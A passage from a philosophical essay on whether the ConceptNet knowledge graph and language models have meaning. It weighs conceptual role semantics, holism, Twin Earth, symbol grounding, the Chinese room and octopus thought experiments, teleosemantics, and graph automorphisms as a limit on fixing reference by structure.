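Another doubt concerns how the models work. Harman treats concepts as symbols in an internal language, and a network's layers of numbers don't look like that. Whether the theory applies to language models is unclear, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), because their processing does not resemble the kind it describes. Piantadosi and Hill had offered an answer to this, based on a technique from mathematical logic called Church encoding, in which parts of one system imitate the behaviour of another. For example, take three functions:

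$$\text{TRUE}(x,y)=x,\qquad \text{FALSE}(x,y)=y,\qquad \text{AND}(p,q)=p(q,p)$$

Suppose TRUE is a function that returns the first of its two inputs and FALSE is one that returns the second. Neither seems to have anything to do with truth. But if AND(p, q) is defined as p(q, p), then AND(TRUE, FALSE) is TRUE(FALSE, TRUE), which is FALSE, and the other three combinations also give the correct results. This shows that a network's numbers could imitate symbols in a similar way, but not that the models do.

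In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) challenge the theory where it looks strongest, on the word "and". Even if a model uses "and" in perfect accordance with the rules, so does an AND-gate, a component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on, and nobody thinks that a gate in an electrical panel means anything. They argue that the rules for "P and Q" give "and" its meaning only if P and Q already stand for statements that can be true or false, and that nothing in a language model stands for such statements.

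A defender of conceptual roles can reply that the gate has only part of the role that "and" plays in a person's thinking. People also combine "and" with "not", "because" and thoughts about rain, and those thoughts have roles of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a bigger structure is still only a structure. The defender's reply also makes the meaning of "and" depend on a great many other concepts, which is a further problem.

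Experts disagree about whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought it could.

### A table and the program that reads it

Piantadosi and Hill write about the internal states of a working network. Applying their argument to ConceptNet requires the further premise that its stored links are the relations that make up a conceptual role.

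Some recent work comes close to accepting it. Søgaard holds that having this kind of meaning amounts to having a world model, which he defines as something that can be represented as a graph of concepts. The graph has to cover a good part of everyday life, and people have to be able to interpret some of its relations. He says that databases such as WordNet can qualify, so ConceptNet presumably can too. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases from dialogues, describes a view on which the connections of "rain" with "wet", "clouds" and "umbrella" are part of what the word means, and ConceptNet contains many connections of this kind.

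Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines a symbol's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deciding, leaving out its other causes and effects. For example, a symbol linking "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal" means "if ... then" because someone who believes the linked sentence and also believes "Felix is a cat" tends to conclude "Felix is an animal".

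| What comes in | What the symbol tends to bring about | ConceptNet as a file | A program that follows IsA links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix is a cat | the thinker concludes that Felix is an animal | nothing | draws the same conclusion |
| Felix is not an animal | the thinker concludes that Felix is not a cat | nothing | nothing, unless a programmer adds a rule |
| Is Felix an animal? | the thinker checks whether Felix is a cat | nothing | traces links from Felix and finds "cat" |

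The ConceptNet file has no conceptual role by itself, but its edges have one in the minds of people who read them. Block treats printed English the same way. He warns readers not to think of words as "inert expressions in dusty books", because what matters is their effect when somebody sees or hears them. He distinguishes this inherited meaning from the meaning of thoughts, which nobody has to read or translate to understand. ConceptNet has at most inherited meaning when nobody is reading it.

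The program in the last column does better because it gives IsA much of the role of "if ... then", and one more rule would supply the rest. Conceptual role theorists hold that the names of nodes never carried the meaning, so it makes no difference to them that the program would run the same way if codes replaced those names. The theory also doesn't require any single component to understand anything. John Searle's Chinese room contains a man who follows rules for symbols he can't read, and Block replies that if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system.

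However, the role depends on the program as much as on the graph. This program draws a conclusion from the edge (cat, IsA, animal), while retrofitting uses the same edge to move two vectors closer together, and the edge counter uses it to add a fraction of a point to a score. The premise is therefore false of ConceptNet alone, but it can be true of ConceptNet together with a program, to the extent that the program draws the conclusions a person would draw from each kind of link. Block lists Woods, who wanted every statement in a network to come with a procedure for checking it, among the supporters of conceptual role semantics.

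A language model that reads ConceptNet's edges draws far more conclusions from them than a program that follows IsA links. But a current model would draw most of the same conclusions about lemons without the edges, so most of the concept's role in reasoning would come from the model.

A graph with a simple program lacks two other parts of a human concept's role, action and responsibility for what one says. Such a program can print that tigers are dangerous, but it never acts to avoid them. Responsibility is central to the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the theory, in which asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and owing reasons for it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that they produce possible moves in the exchange of reasons, while people decide what standing the moves have. ConceptNet 3 divided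 the work similarly by letting users vote statements up or down.

### Every changed edge, a changed meaning

If the meaning of "lemon" is its role, and its role includes all its connections, then any new connection changes the meaning. This is holism, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), think it is very hard for the theory to avoid. Block (1993) sets out the difficulty in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* before replying to it. Suppose you conclude "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" and your friend does not. "Snake" then has a different role, and so a different meaning, for each of you. If you accept "rattling snakes are dangerous" and your friend rejects it, you haven't disagreed, because the sentence means something different to each of you. You can't change your mind either, because the sentence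 you reject tomorrow won't mean what it meant when you accepted it today.

For Quillian, a concept included everything one could reach by following links from its node. On this view, when ConceptNet 5.8 replaced the French and German dictionary data, it would have changed the meaning of every term connected to any of those entries by a chain of links. The English word "lemon" is almost certainly one of those terms, but nobody who used both versions would say that its meaning changed in May 2020.

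Some philosophers accept holism. William Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defends the view that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. The more common reply, which Block favours, is to measure how similar two meanings are instead of treating them as either the same or different. Similarity is easy to measure in a graph. If "lemon" has 50 edges and a new release drops two and adds three, the two versions share 48 edges out of 53, a similarity of 0.91. People could then disagree about rattlesnakes because their concepts of a snake are similar enough.

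Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity is any easier to define than sameness, and the example shows why. To count an edge to "sour" as shared, I had to assume that "sour" is the same concept in both versions. ConceptNet guarantees this with an identifier, `/c/en/sour`, which is just the spelling of an English word. Two people's minds have no common identifiers, so we would need another way to tell that your concept of sourness matches mine before counting the connections to it. Comparing the overall patterns of connections might work, but only if the patterns match in just one way.

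### Which links count

The alternative to holism is that only some connections belong to a word's meaning. The traditional candidates are analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone, such as the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". The step from "snake" to "dangerous if it rattles" depends on facts about snakes, so people could disagree about it and still mean the same thing by "snake".

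The trouble is that W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers in the 1950s that no principled line separates the two kinds of inference. Fodor and Lepore use this to build a dilemma. Meanings must be compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and the way they are put together. Otherwise nobody could understand phrases they had never heard. But roles don't seem to combine like this, as you can see by treating a role as a set of probabilities. Imagine two worlds, each with 1,000 cows, ten of them brown, and 100,000 brown things:

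| | Dangerous cows | Dangerous brown things | Chance that a brown cow is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 9, all brown | 9, all cows | 90% |
| World B | 9, all white | 9, all dogs | 0% |

In two imagined worlds, a cow has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous and a brown thing has a 0.009% chance, but brown cows are dangerous in one world and harmless in the other. Those two chances therefore don't settle what to conclude from "brown cow". Only analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "animal", carry over from the words to the phrase. Fodor and Lepore conclude that one of three ideas has to be given up: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, or that Quine was right to reject the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

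Block replies that the role of "cow" includes more than one number. It also includes how dangerous a cow is likely to be if it is brown, which differs between the two worlds. The role of the phrase then does depend only on the roles of its words. This reply works logically, but it requires putting everything one believes about brown cows into the role of "cow". Block acknowledges that it does not explain how people actually put new thoughts together, which would need a separate psychological theory.

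ConceptNet doesn't combine meanings. "Catching fish" is a node with its own edges, and it inherits nothing from "fish" unless a program or a volunteer connects the two. ConceptNet also can't mark an edge as analytic (true by virtue of meaning). Woods raised largely the same problem from an engineering perspective when he complained that networks mix links that build up a concept with links that state facts about it.

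Others object that Quine's conclusion would be a problem for every theory of meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Paul Boghossian that starts from "all bachelors are unmarried men". Replacing "bachelors" with its synonym "unmarried men" gives "all unmarried men are unmarried men", which is a truth of logic. If there is no fact about whether the first sentence is analytic, there is no fact about whether "bachelors" and "unmarried men" are synonyms, and then it is hard to see how there could be facts about meaning at all.

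Even if there were a clear line between analytic inferences and the rest, the analytic ones would be too few to determine meaning. Block points out that they don't distinguish "cat" from "dog". Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If codes replace the names, both descriptions become "G1s are animals and grown-up G2s". Dogs bark and cats purr, but a dictionary-style definition doesn't need to mention that. If meaning is conceptual role, it must include some ordinary facts like these, and a commonsense graph contains more of what matters than a dictionary does. This makes the small part of ConceptNet that volunteers wrote more important than its size suggests.

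Some of what the volunteers wrote is mistaken, so not all of it need belong to the meanings of their words. People's reasoning contains mistakes too. Someone who takes a coyote for a dog makes a faulty connection with the concept of a dog, and a theory that counted every connection as part of meaning would include that one. A slur may carry an inference from somebody's nationality to a bad character, but as the philosopher Timothy Williamson observes, people who would never draw that inference still understand the word, which is why it offends them. So the connections that make up a word's meaning can't just be the ones a person accepts. Brandom and others say they are the inferences one ought to draw. ConceptNet's weights mostly reflect how many people made a statement, not whether people ought to infer it.

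### The same graph on another planet

Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on which links count. In it, a planet called Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there call "water", is XYZ instead of H₂O. Someone on Earth who knows no chemistry and their counterpart on Twin Earth have had the same sensations and draw the same conclusions, so "water" has the same role in both their heads. But the person on Earth is talking about H₂O and the counterpart about XYZ.

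A copy of ConceptNet would be just as accurate on Twin Earth, apart from any edges about hydrogen or oxygen. The edge (water, UsedFor, drinking) is correct there, and so are the edges from "water" to "wet", "lake" and "tea". Nothing else in the file determines which liquid the "water" node stands for, and in our copy it stands for H₂O because the people who wrote it live on Earth.

Some defenders of conceptual role deny that the two speakers mean different things. On their view, "water" means something like "the colourless, odourless liquid in our lakes and rivers" on both planets, and it refers to different liquids only because "our" refers to different lakes and rivers. Meaning then stays inside the head while the referent varies, much as "I" refers to a different person for each speaker.

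Another answer, from Harman, is that a concept's role includes perceiving things and acting on them, so the roles of "water" on Earth and Twin Earth were never the same, because people on Earth drink and swim in H₂O. Block calls these roles long-armed because they reach out into the world, and contrasts them with short-armed roles, which stop at the skin. An astronaut from Earth who splashes down in a Twin Earth lake and radios home "surrounded by water" is in contact with XYZ, but Putnam would say the message is false. Harman replies that the role depends on what the astronaut normally deals with. A graph of words lacks the perception and action parts of both kinds of role until it belongs to a system that perceives and acts, so ConceptNet captures less of a concept's role on Harman's theory than on Block's.

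### Two-factor theories

Block prefers to divide meaning in two. The internal factor is conceptual role, which stops at the skin. The external factor is the connection between a word and what it refers to. Some other theory has to explain that connection, perhaps one about how uses of the word trace back to the thing. Each factor can stay the same while the other changes:

| Expressions compared | Internal factor | External factor |
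|---|---|---|
| "Superman" and "Clark Kent" | different | same |
| "water" on Earth and on Twin Earth | same | different |
| "I", as you use it and as I use it | same | different |

The internal factor explains what people do, and the external factor explains whether what they say is true. If your trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, you jump in because you think that water puts out fires. Your double on Twin Earth jumps into a pool of XYZ for the same reason.

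The division also helps with an objection from Fodor. He compared role theories to the claim that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means directions for looking the sentence up on a library shelf. Following the directions would lead you only to more words, never to Napoleon. Block replies that the external factor, not the internal one, is meant to connect the sentence to Napoleon. Fred Dretske similarly complained that you can't get ice cream by turning the crank faster if you haven't put in any cream, by which he meant a connection to the world. Block says a two-factor theory includes the cream as well as the crank.

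Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps a sentence's conceptual role matched to its truth conditions. If the two factors are independent, there could be a sentence with the conceptual role of "water is greenish" that is true only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in the theory rules this out, and that anyone who believes in both inferences and truth faces the same question. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the two factors match so well in practice. They probably match because people learn most words while dealing with the things the words refer to, so the inferences they draw about water come partly from experience with water. A knowledge graph's edges reflect this experience only because people who had it wrote them.

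The share of a word's meaning that belongs to each factor probably varies from word to word. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, theories built on causes look promising for concepts close to perception and hopeless for ones like democracy and mathematics, while theories built on inference have the opposite strengths. "And" needs little or no external factor, "checkmate" not much more, and "lemon" a good deal. On a two-factor theory, ConceptNet and a suitable program could supply some of the internal factor for "lemon", and more of it as the edges and rules improved. No number of additional edges between terms would supply the external factor, which the program would have to get from its users, from the people who wrote the graph, or from contact with lemons.

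## The objection that relations without the world carry no meaning

On a two-factor theory, ConceptNet could supply part of the meaning of "lemon" even though nothing connects its nodes to lemons. Stevan Harnad's argument implies that the graph supplies much less. If no word in a system is linked to anything outside it, explaining each word by the others leaves them all unexplained, however many links there are between them.

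### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's target was the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, which had dominated cognitive science for years when Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* appeared in 1990. A symbol system in this sense is a set of arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, together with explicit rules for combining them. The rules go by the shape of the tokens alone, yet people can interpret the whole system as describing something. To a program that follows ConceptNet's IsA links, for instance, the "shape" of the lemon node is the string `/c/en/lemon`. The argument has six steps:

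1. The rules respond to the shapes of tokens and never to what the tokens stand for.
2. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but the system would run the same way without their interpretation.
3. Inside the system, nothing explains a token except other tokens.
4. If none of the tokens has a meaning to start with, explaining them by each other can't give them one.
5. A symbol system therefore has only borrowed meaning, which depends on the people who interpret it.
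6. Thoughts have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them, so thinking can't be only the manipulation of symbols.

Defenders of conceptual role reject step 4 because their theory doesn't require any single token to have a meaning beforehand. Harnad's best support for the step is the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

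A person who already speaks one language might, with great effort, learn another from a dictionary written only in that other language. People have deciphered ancient scripts in much this way, relying on the language they knew and on what they knew about the world. Harnad thinks that a learner with no first language could not do it, because each string of shapes they looked up would lead only to more shapes and never to what any of them mean. He thinks that a pure symbol system is in the same position.

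The example fits ConceptNet closely. Most of its edges come from Wiktionary, and Quillian's method of following links outward from a word is much like looking up one definition after another in Harnad's dictionary. ConceptNet often keeps only a link where Wiktionary has a whole definition, so it gives the learner less information. Its translations don't solve the problem either. Someone who speaks English can learn from ConceptNet that "studený" is Czech for "cold", but a program that knows neither language just gets two connected strings.

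The usual reply at the time was that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this named the hard part without explaining it, because working out the right connection is nearly the whole problem of explaining the mind. Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses. A system that sees horses keeps copies of the shapes they cast on its retina or camera, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has enough such names, it can build others from descriptions, such as "a lemon is a yellow fruit that is sour". ConceptNet's IsA and HasProperty edges could supply these descriptions, but the graph has no way to learn the first names from the senses.

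### The Chinese room and the octopus

Harnad took one of his two examples from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with rule books that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. The rules are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the characters. Since a computer running the same rules would do nothing more than he does, Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. Giving the room cameras and a robot's body doesn't obviously help. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) reports general agreement that signals from sensors would just be more input that Searle didn't understand. Harnad's proposal avoids this problem only if a copy of a horse's outline isn't a symbol, and so isn't one more thing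 to look up.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models. In their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Then a bear attacks one islander, who begs for advice on fighting it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would give itself away here, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

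Bender and Koller argue that text contains only form, which they define as any observable realisation of language. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and argue that nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one of the things it relates. They conclude that a system trained on form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

Most of the dispute is over the claim that form on its own can't reveal the relation. Gubelmann adds two islanders to the story, both experts on bears, who talk only about fending them off with sticks. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could give excellent advice without ever having met a stick. If the octopus failed to help, that wouldn't prove much anyway, since few people know how to fight a bear. Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, including another of Bender and Koller's examples,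 how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore assume that the islanders never notice the switch, and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then, which good advice can't settle.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that form and meaning are so separate. Events in a story tend to appear in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and words for closely related things tend to be close together in a sentence. Someone with enough text can therefore learn about the world from the text's form. Søgaard makes a related point about Searle and Bender and Koller. To get from "this system was trained on syntax" to "this system has no semantics", they need the premise that syntax can't produce semantics, and Søgaard regards that premise as an empirical claim that may be false.

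These replies show that the octopus could learn a lot about how things on the islands are arranged, but not that its signal for "coconut" would be about coconuts.

### Five things that "grounding" can mean

Harnad wrote about symbols, whereas a language model works with vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for vectors, since an array of numbers isn't about anything merely because it lies near other arrays. They call this the vector grounding problem, and it applies to Numberbatch as much as to a language model. People who discuss it often misunderstand each other because researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to ConceptNet.

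| Kind of grounding | What it connects | ConceptNet's "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state with the things it is about | the point in dispute |
| Sensorimotor | a word with stored sights, sounds and movements | none |
| Relational | a word with other words | plenty, such as (dog, HasA, tail) |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word, as they work out a shared understanding | none, since the graph doesn't converse |
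| Epistemic | a word with information in a knowledge base | ConceptNet is the knowledge base |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding gets off Harnad's merry-go-round, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. The exceptions are words like "and", which don't stand for things. A stored image of a dog, like the word, needs something that makes it represent a dog, so they think Harnad's appeal to the senses doesn't solve his problem. This is a little unfair, because in Harnad's proposal a horse itself causes the copy on the retina, and that causal link is supposed to make the copy represent the horse.

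The point about knowledge bases applies to the systems that answered CommonsenseQA questions. When such a system looks up "desk" in ConceptNet, its words gain epistemic grounding. But the entries in a knowledge base also need a source of meaning, so ConceptNet can't connect a model's words to the world unless its own words are already connected to it.

### Two conditions for being about something

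Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of referential grounding from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state is about by its function. The state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept past hearts and their owners in existence.

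The condition about function makes mistakes possible. Cells in the visual cortex respond to the boundaries of objects, and some optical illusions make them respond where there is no boundary. This counts as an error because evolution selected the cells to detect boundaries. Smoke without fire is not an error, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire. Information alone is not enough for meaning, since anything that can be true must also be able to be false.

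Language models meet the condition about information indirectly, because people who dealt with the world wrote the text the models are trained on. Most of us are connected to enriched uranium no more directly. We have never been near any, and our word for it refers to uranium through a chain of other people.

Function is harder to establish, since a model's immediate task during basic training is only to predict the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage, when developers train a chatbot on human judgments of its answers. Suppose that judges see pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then strengthens whatever internal states led to the truthful answers, because those states carried information about how things are. Success no longer depends only on the text. On this account, a chatbot that sometimes makes things up can still have states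 that are about the world, just as the visual cortex can.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough for meaning. Researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in a board game, and it developed internal states that tracked the positions on the board. Changing those states changed the moves it predicted. But a board game has a few fixed rules, and in a 2026 blog post Coelho Mollo and Millière still limit their claim to certain domains. They also suggest in the post that a model's states might be about features of the world for which people have no concepts.

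Two models could have exactly the same internal numbers, one through training on human judgments and the other by luck, so that the same training changed nothing. Søgaard objects that the theory, because it relies on history, gives meaning only to the first, and that this leads to absurd cases in practice because developers constantly copy models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the result. For them, a model that got its numbers by chance would have no functions, so none of its outputs could count as correct or mistaken. A commenter on their blog post had the opposite worry, that the theory attributes meaning to too many systems. Engineers also tune an ordinary feedback controller, the kind that holds a machine at a steady speed, until its internal states guide it successfully, and few people think that it means anything.

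### Ancestry and contact

Harnad answered in a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*. He argued that a word is directly grounded for you if you can recognise and handle the things it refers to. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions, but some must be grounded directly or the definitions would be circular. In his view, a language model's words are grounded for the people who read them and wrote its training text, but not for the model. He would take a robot seriously as a candidate for grounding if it learned to recognise and handle enough things for itself.

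Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, published in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, attacks the theory of function itself, teleosemantics, which became known for its accounts of animals. A frog has cells that respond to flies, and frogs whose cells responded to the wrong things went hungry. So the world selected these cells, and they are about something in that same world. A chatbot's training selects for text that human judges approve of. The judges know the world, but the model receives only their verdicts on pieces of text, so in Cojocariu's view its connection to the world derives from theirs.

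Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away. Fires are distant causes of a model's states, because people saw fires and wrote about them, but no fire switches those states on and off. Suppose that settlers take a language model to Mars. They soon associate "outside" and "fresh air" with different things, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars.

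The example shows less than Cojocariu wants it to. A current model would probably stop giving that advice once told it was on Mars, because it has text about Mars too. A letter from a friend who thinks you still live in Leeds is out of date, but it is still about you. Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the place. A map of Paris made that way is still a map of Paris, and Coelho Mollo and Millière use a map of Paris as an example of something that refers. The difference between ancestry and coupling explains why a model can't notice a change in the world by itself, but the case of uranium suggests that not every word needs coupling to refer.

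Another criticism concerns the scope of teleosemantics. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that the theory was meant to explain what a state is about in a system already organised to have such states, not how the system came to be organised that way. Cojocariu similarly complains that the theory takes the frog's contact with flies for granted and then redescribes it.

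### Getting round the problem, or never having it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that these models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a statement about the world. In the first, the person consults books or other content and interprets what they find. In the second, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of symbols, and the person interprets the string. People also have direct experience of the world, but the model relies on content that people have already connected to it.

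Floridi and colleagues use this comparison to define when a model's answer is sound. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. Then the answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of statements that a user can draw from the model's answer and $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content. If the answer implies that lemons are sour and grow underground, and reliable sources support only the sourness, it isn't sound. A falsehood that all the reliable sources share would pass, so the standard measures agreement with what people have written and not with the world.

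Their conclusion depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison. They deliberately leave out the model's inner workings, and in their scheme only the user turns the output into a statement about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in those inner workings.

Gubelmann thinks that the problem never applied to language models. He argues that it arose from the idea that people think in an inner language of symbols. Nobody is aware of using this inner language, so it makes sense to ask how its symbols could mean anything. English words differ because people use them with one another and hold each other to norms of correct use. On this view, "dog" gets its meaning from those norms and doesn't need a separate connection to dogs. He sees no good reason to think that language models run on such an inner language, so he sees no reason to raise the problem for them.

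This works well for the words themselves, but it leaves open whether a model that produces "dog" is following the norms or only producing text that fits them. Harnad himself drew this distinction with a thermostat, which one can describe as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" even though the rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasise intentions in arguing that language models' outputs have no meaning. Most expressions could mean several things, and the intention of the speaker or writer decides between them. When a person writes "lead", their intention determines whether it means the metal or the leash. They hold that a model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its outputs mean.

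### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the parties by their answers to two questions. The first is whether a language model has inferential semantics, which covers the relations between pieces of text. The second is whether it has referential semantics, which covers what the text is about, and if so, where that comes from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, among others, trace it to communicative chains. You can refer to Aristotle because you got the name from people who got it from others, back to people who knew him, and on this view a model can join the chain by learning from text. Søgaard counts 16 logically possible positions, five of which people have defended.

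| Position | Relations between words | Reference to things | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | no | no | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | yes | no | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill |
| Matching structure | yes | yes, because the pattern of the model's vectors matches other records of the world | Søgaard, in earlier papers |
| Communicative chains | yes | yes, through the people who wrote the text | Mandelkern and Linzen |
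| Chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière, in 2023 |

Søgaard suspects that people in the top row belong in the one below it, since they can hardly deny that models draw correct inferences. Harnad, Cojocariu, and Floridi and colleagues also fit best under "relations only", because they grant that models have mastered the patterns of language but deny that models have any contact of their own with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since moved slightly away from the bottom row with their tentative argument about prediction. Gubelmann doesn't fit anywhere, because he rejects the idea that reference is what is missing. Søgaard's own view is a sixth combination, in which matching structure fixes the reference of some words, such as colour words, and communicative chains fix the reference of others, such as proper names.

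### Whose meaning does ConceptNet have?

ConceptNet gets different results from a language model on these tests because people wrote or approved many of its edges directly. Volunteers entered facts such as (lemon, HasProperty, sour) because they had tasted lemons, and they would have entered something else if lemons were sweet. The edge therefore carries information about lemons, through a shorter causal chain than the one from lemons to a language model.

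The graph even has something like a history of selection, because users' votes and repeated entries mark some edges as ones that people judged true, much as judges choose between a chatbot's answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the system to use the information to guide what it does, and the graph is a file that doesn't do anything. The edge counter does act on edges, and training adjusted its weights until it chose right answers. But that training selected how much an AtLocation edge should count in general, without selecting the particular edge between "desk" and "schoolroom" or giving it a function.

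Another way to assess a system is to grade it on several criteria at once. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose five, and their verdict on text-only language models is that they are partly grounded. They did not assess ConceptNet, but what it contains suggests these answers:

| Criterion | What it asks | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Does the system itself connect symbols with meanings? | no, people do it |
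| Preservation | Do single words keep their intended meanings? | often, but several meanings share the node "lead" |
| Faithfulness | Do the results match what people meant, and did success at the task shape the system? | raters accepted most of the commonsense edges, but programs' successes and failures don't change the graph |
| Robustness | Does a small change in wording do little harm? | no, since an exact search for "recyclable materials" misses the edge to "recycled" |
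| Compositionality | Does the meaning of a phrase come from its words? | no, "catching fish" inherits nothing from "fish" |

ConceptNet does worst on authenticity, which is the same problem Harnad raised. A language model at least develops its own internal states through training, while ConceptNet's software stores what it was given.

An edge can get its meaning from the person who wrote it, and it would keep that meaning even if every reader disappeared. Nobody today can read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but its inscriptions presumably still mean something, because the people who wrote them meant something. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about photocopies. The text on a copy means what its author meant by it, whereas ants that happen to trace a word in the sand have written nothing, even if a passer-by can read it. An edge from a volunteer is much closer to the photocopy,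 and ConceptNet even stores the original sentence beside it. Harnad would still call the edge's meaning borrowed, as he does the meaning of the symbols in a book, but it is borrowed from the writer rather than the reader.

Some of the graph's faults also come from losing what the writers meant. Whoever typed a fact about "lead" knew which sense they meant, but the shared node doesn't record it. Links made from dictionary entries for slurs likewise lost the editors' warnings. Unlike photocopying, extraction can therefore change a meaning or destroy part of it.

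Software can add edges that no person wrote, as when Liu and Singh's program inferred (fruit, PropertyOf, sweet). The words came from people, but a rule combined them, and the triple's meaning depends on what people use such a triple to say. The graph that West and colleagues had GPT-3 write is a larger case. If language models can refer, its triples may be about people and their wishes in their own right. If they can't, the triples are closer to the ants' writing, although people checked some of them, so those also rest on human judgment.

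None of this gives a program that loads the graph any share of the writers' meaning. If Searle's room contained a Chinese encyclopedia, it would hold many true statements about lemons, but Searle still couldn't tell which ones were about lemons. On the view that reference passes along communicative chains, Searle lacks a place in the chain, and he could get one by learning Chinese from people who speak it. A program that only matches strings in ConceptNet hasn't joined the chain either. There is a stronger case that a language model has joined it by learning to use "lemon" from millions of people's sentences, even if the model has never read any of the graph's edges.

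## Whether relations alone can fix what words refer to

Søgaard's idea of matching structure could explain how words refer to things without relying on a chain of speakers. If only the facts about lemons fit the pattern of links around "lemon", that pattern alone might determine that the word refers to lemons, whoever wrote it down. ConceptNet is suitable for testing this idea because replacing its names with codes leaves only the pattern of links.

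### Fire and ice

Take a graph with four edges:

- (fire, HasProperty, hot)
- (ice, HasProperty, cold)
- (hot, Antonym, cold)
- (fire, Antonym, ice)

Swapping "fire" with "ice" and "hot" with "cold" throughout leaves the graph unchanged. The two HasProperty edges change places. The other two become (cold, Antonym, hot) and (ice, Antonym, fire), which are the same edges as before because Antonym has no direction. Someone given the graph with codes in place of the four words could tell that two codes stand for things and two for properties, and which property belongs to which thing, but nothing in the graph would show them which thing is fire.

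Mathematicians call such a swap an automorphism. It is a one-to-one function $f$ from the nodes to the nodes such that

$$(x,R,y)\text{ is in the graph}\iff(f(x),R,f(y))\text{ is in the graph.}$$

Every graph has a trivial automorphism that leaves each node where it is. If a graph has any others, its relations alone can't distinguish a node they move from the node whose place it takes.

Adding one more edge, (ice, MadeOf, water), breaks the symmetry, because the swap would turn it into (fire, MadeOf, water), which isn't in the graph. Each of the five nodes can now be identified by its relations. "Water" is the only node at the end of a MadeOf edge, and "ice" is the only one at the start. "Cold" is the property of ice, "fire" is the opposite of ice, and "hot" is the remaining node. Pointing at a fire and naming its code would also break the symmetry, without the extra edge. "Fire" would then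 be an anchor, a term that gets its referent from outside the graph, and the relations would identify the other three nodes.

The common words in ConceptNet probably have enough edges to be unique in this way, but many obscure ones do not. If two rare words each have only one edge, a RelatedTo link to "plant", swapping them would leave the graph unchanged.

Even a graph without symmetry can fit more than one part of the world. Coal is black, snow is white, black and white are opposites, and snow consists of water. If coal and snow also count as opposites, they fit the five-edge graph as well as fire and ice do. More edges would presumably rule out coal and snow, so one might hope that a big enough graph would fit only the things it is about.

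### Five spoons

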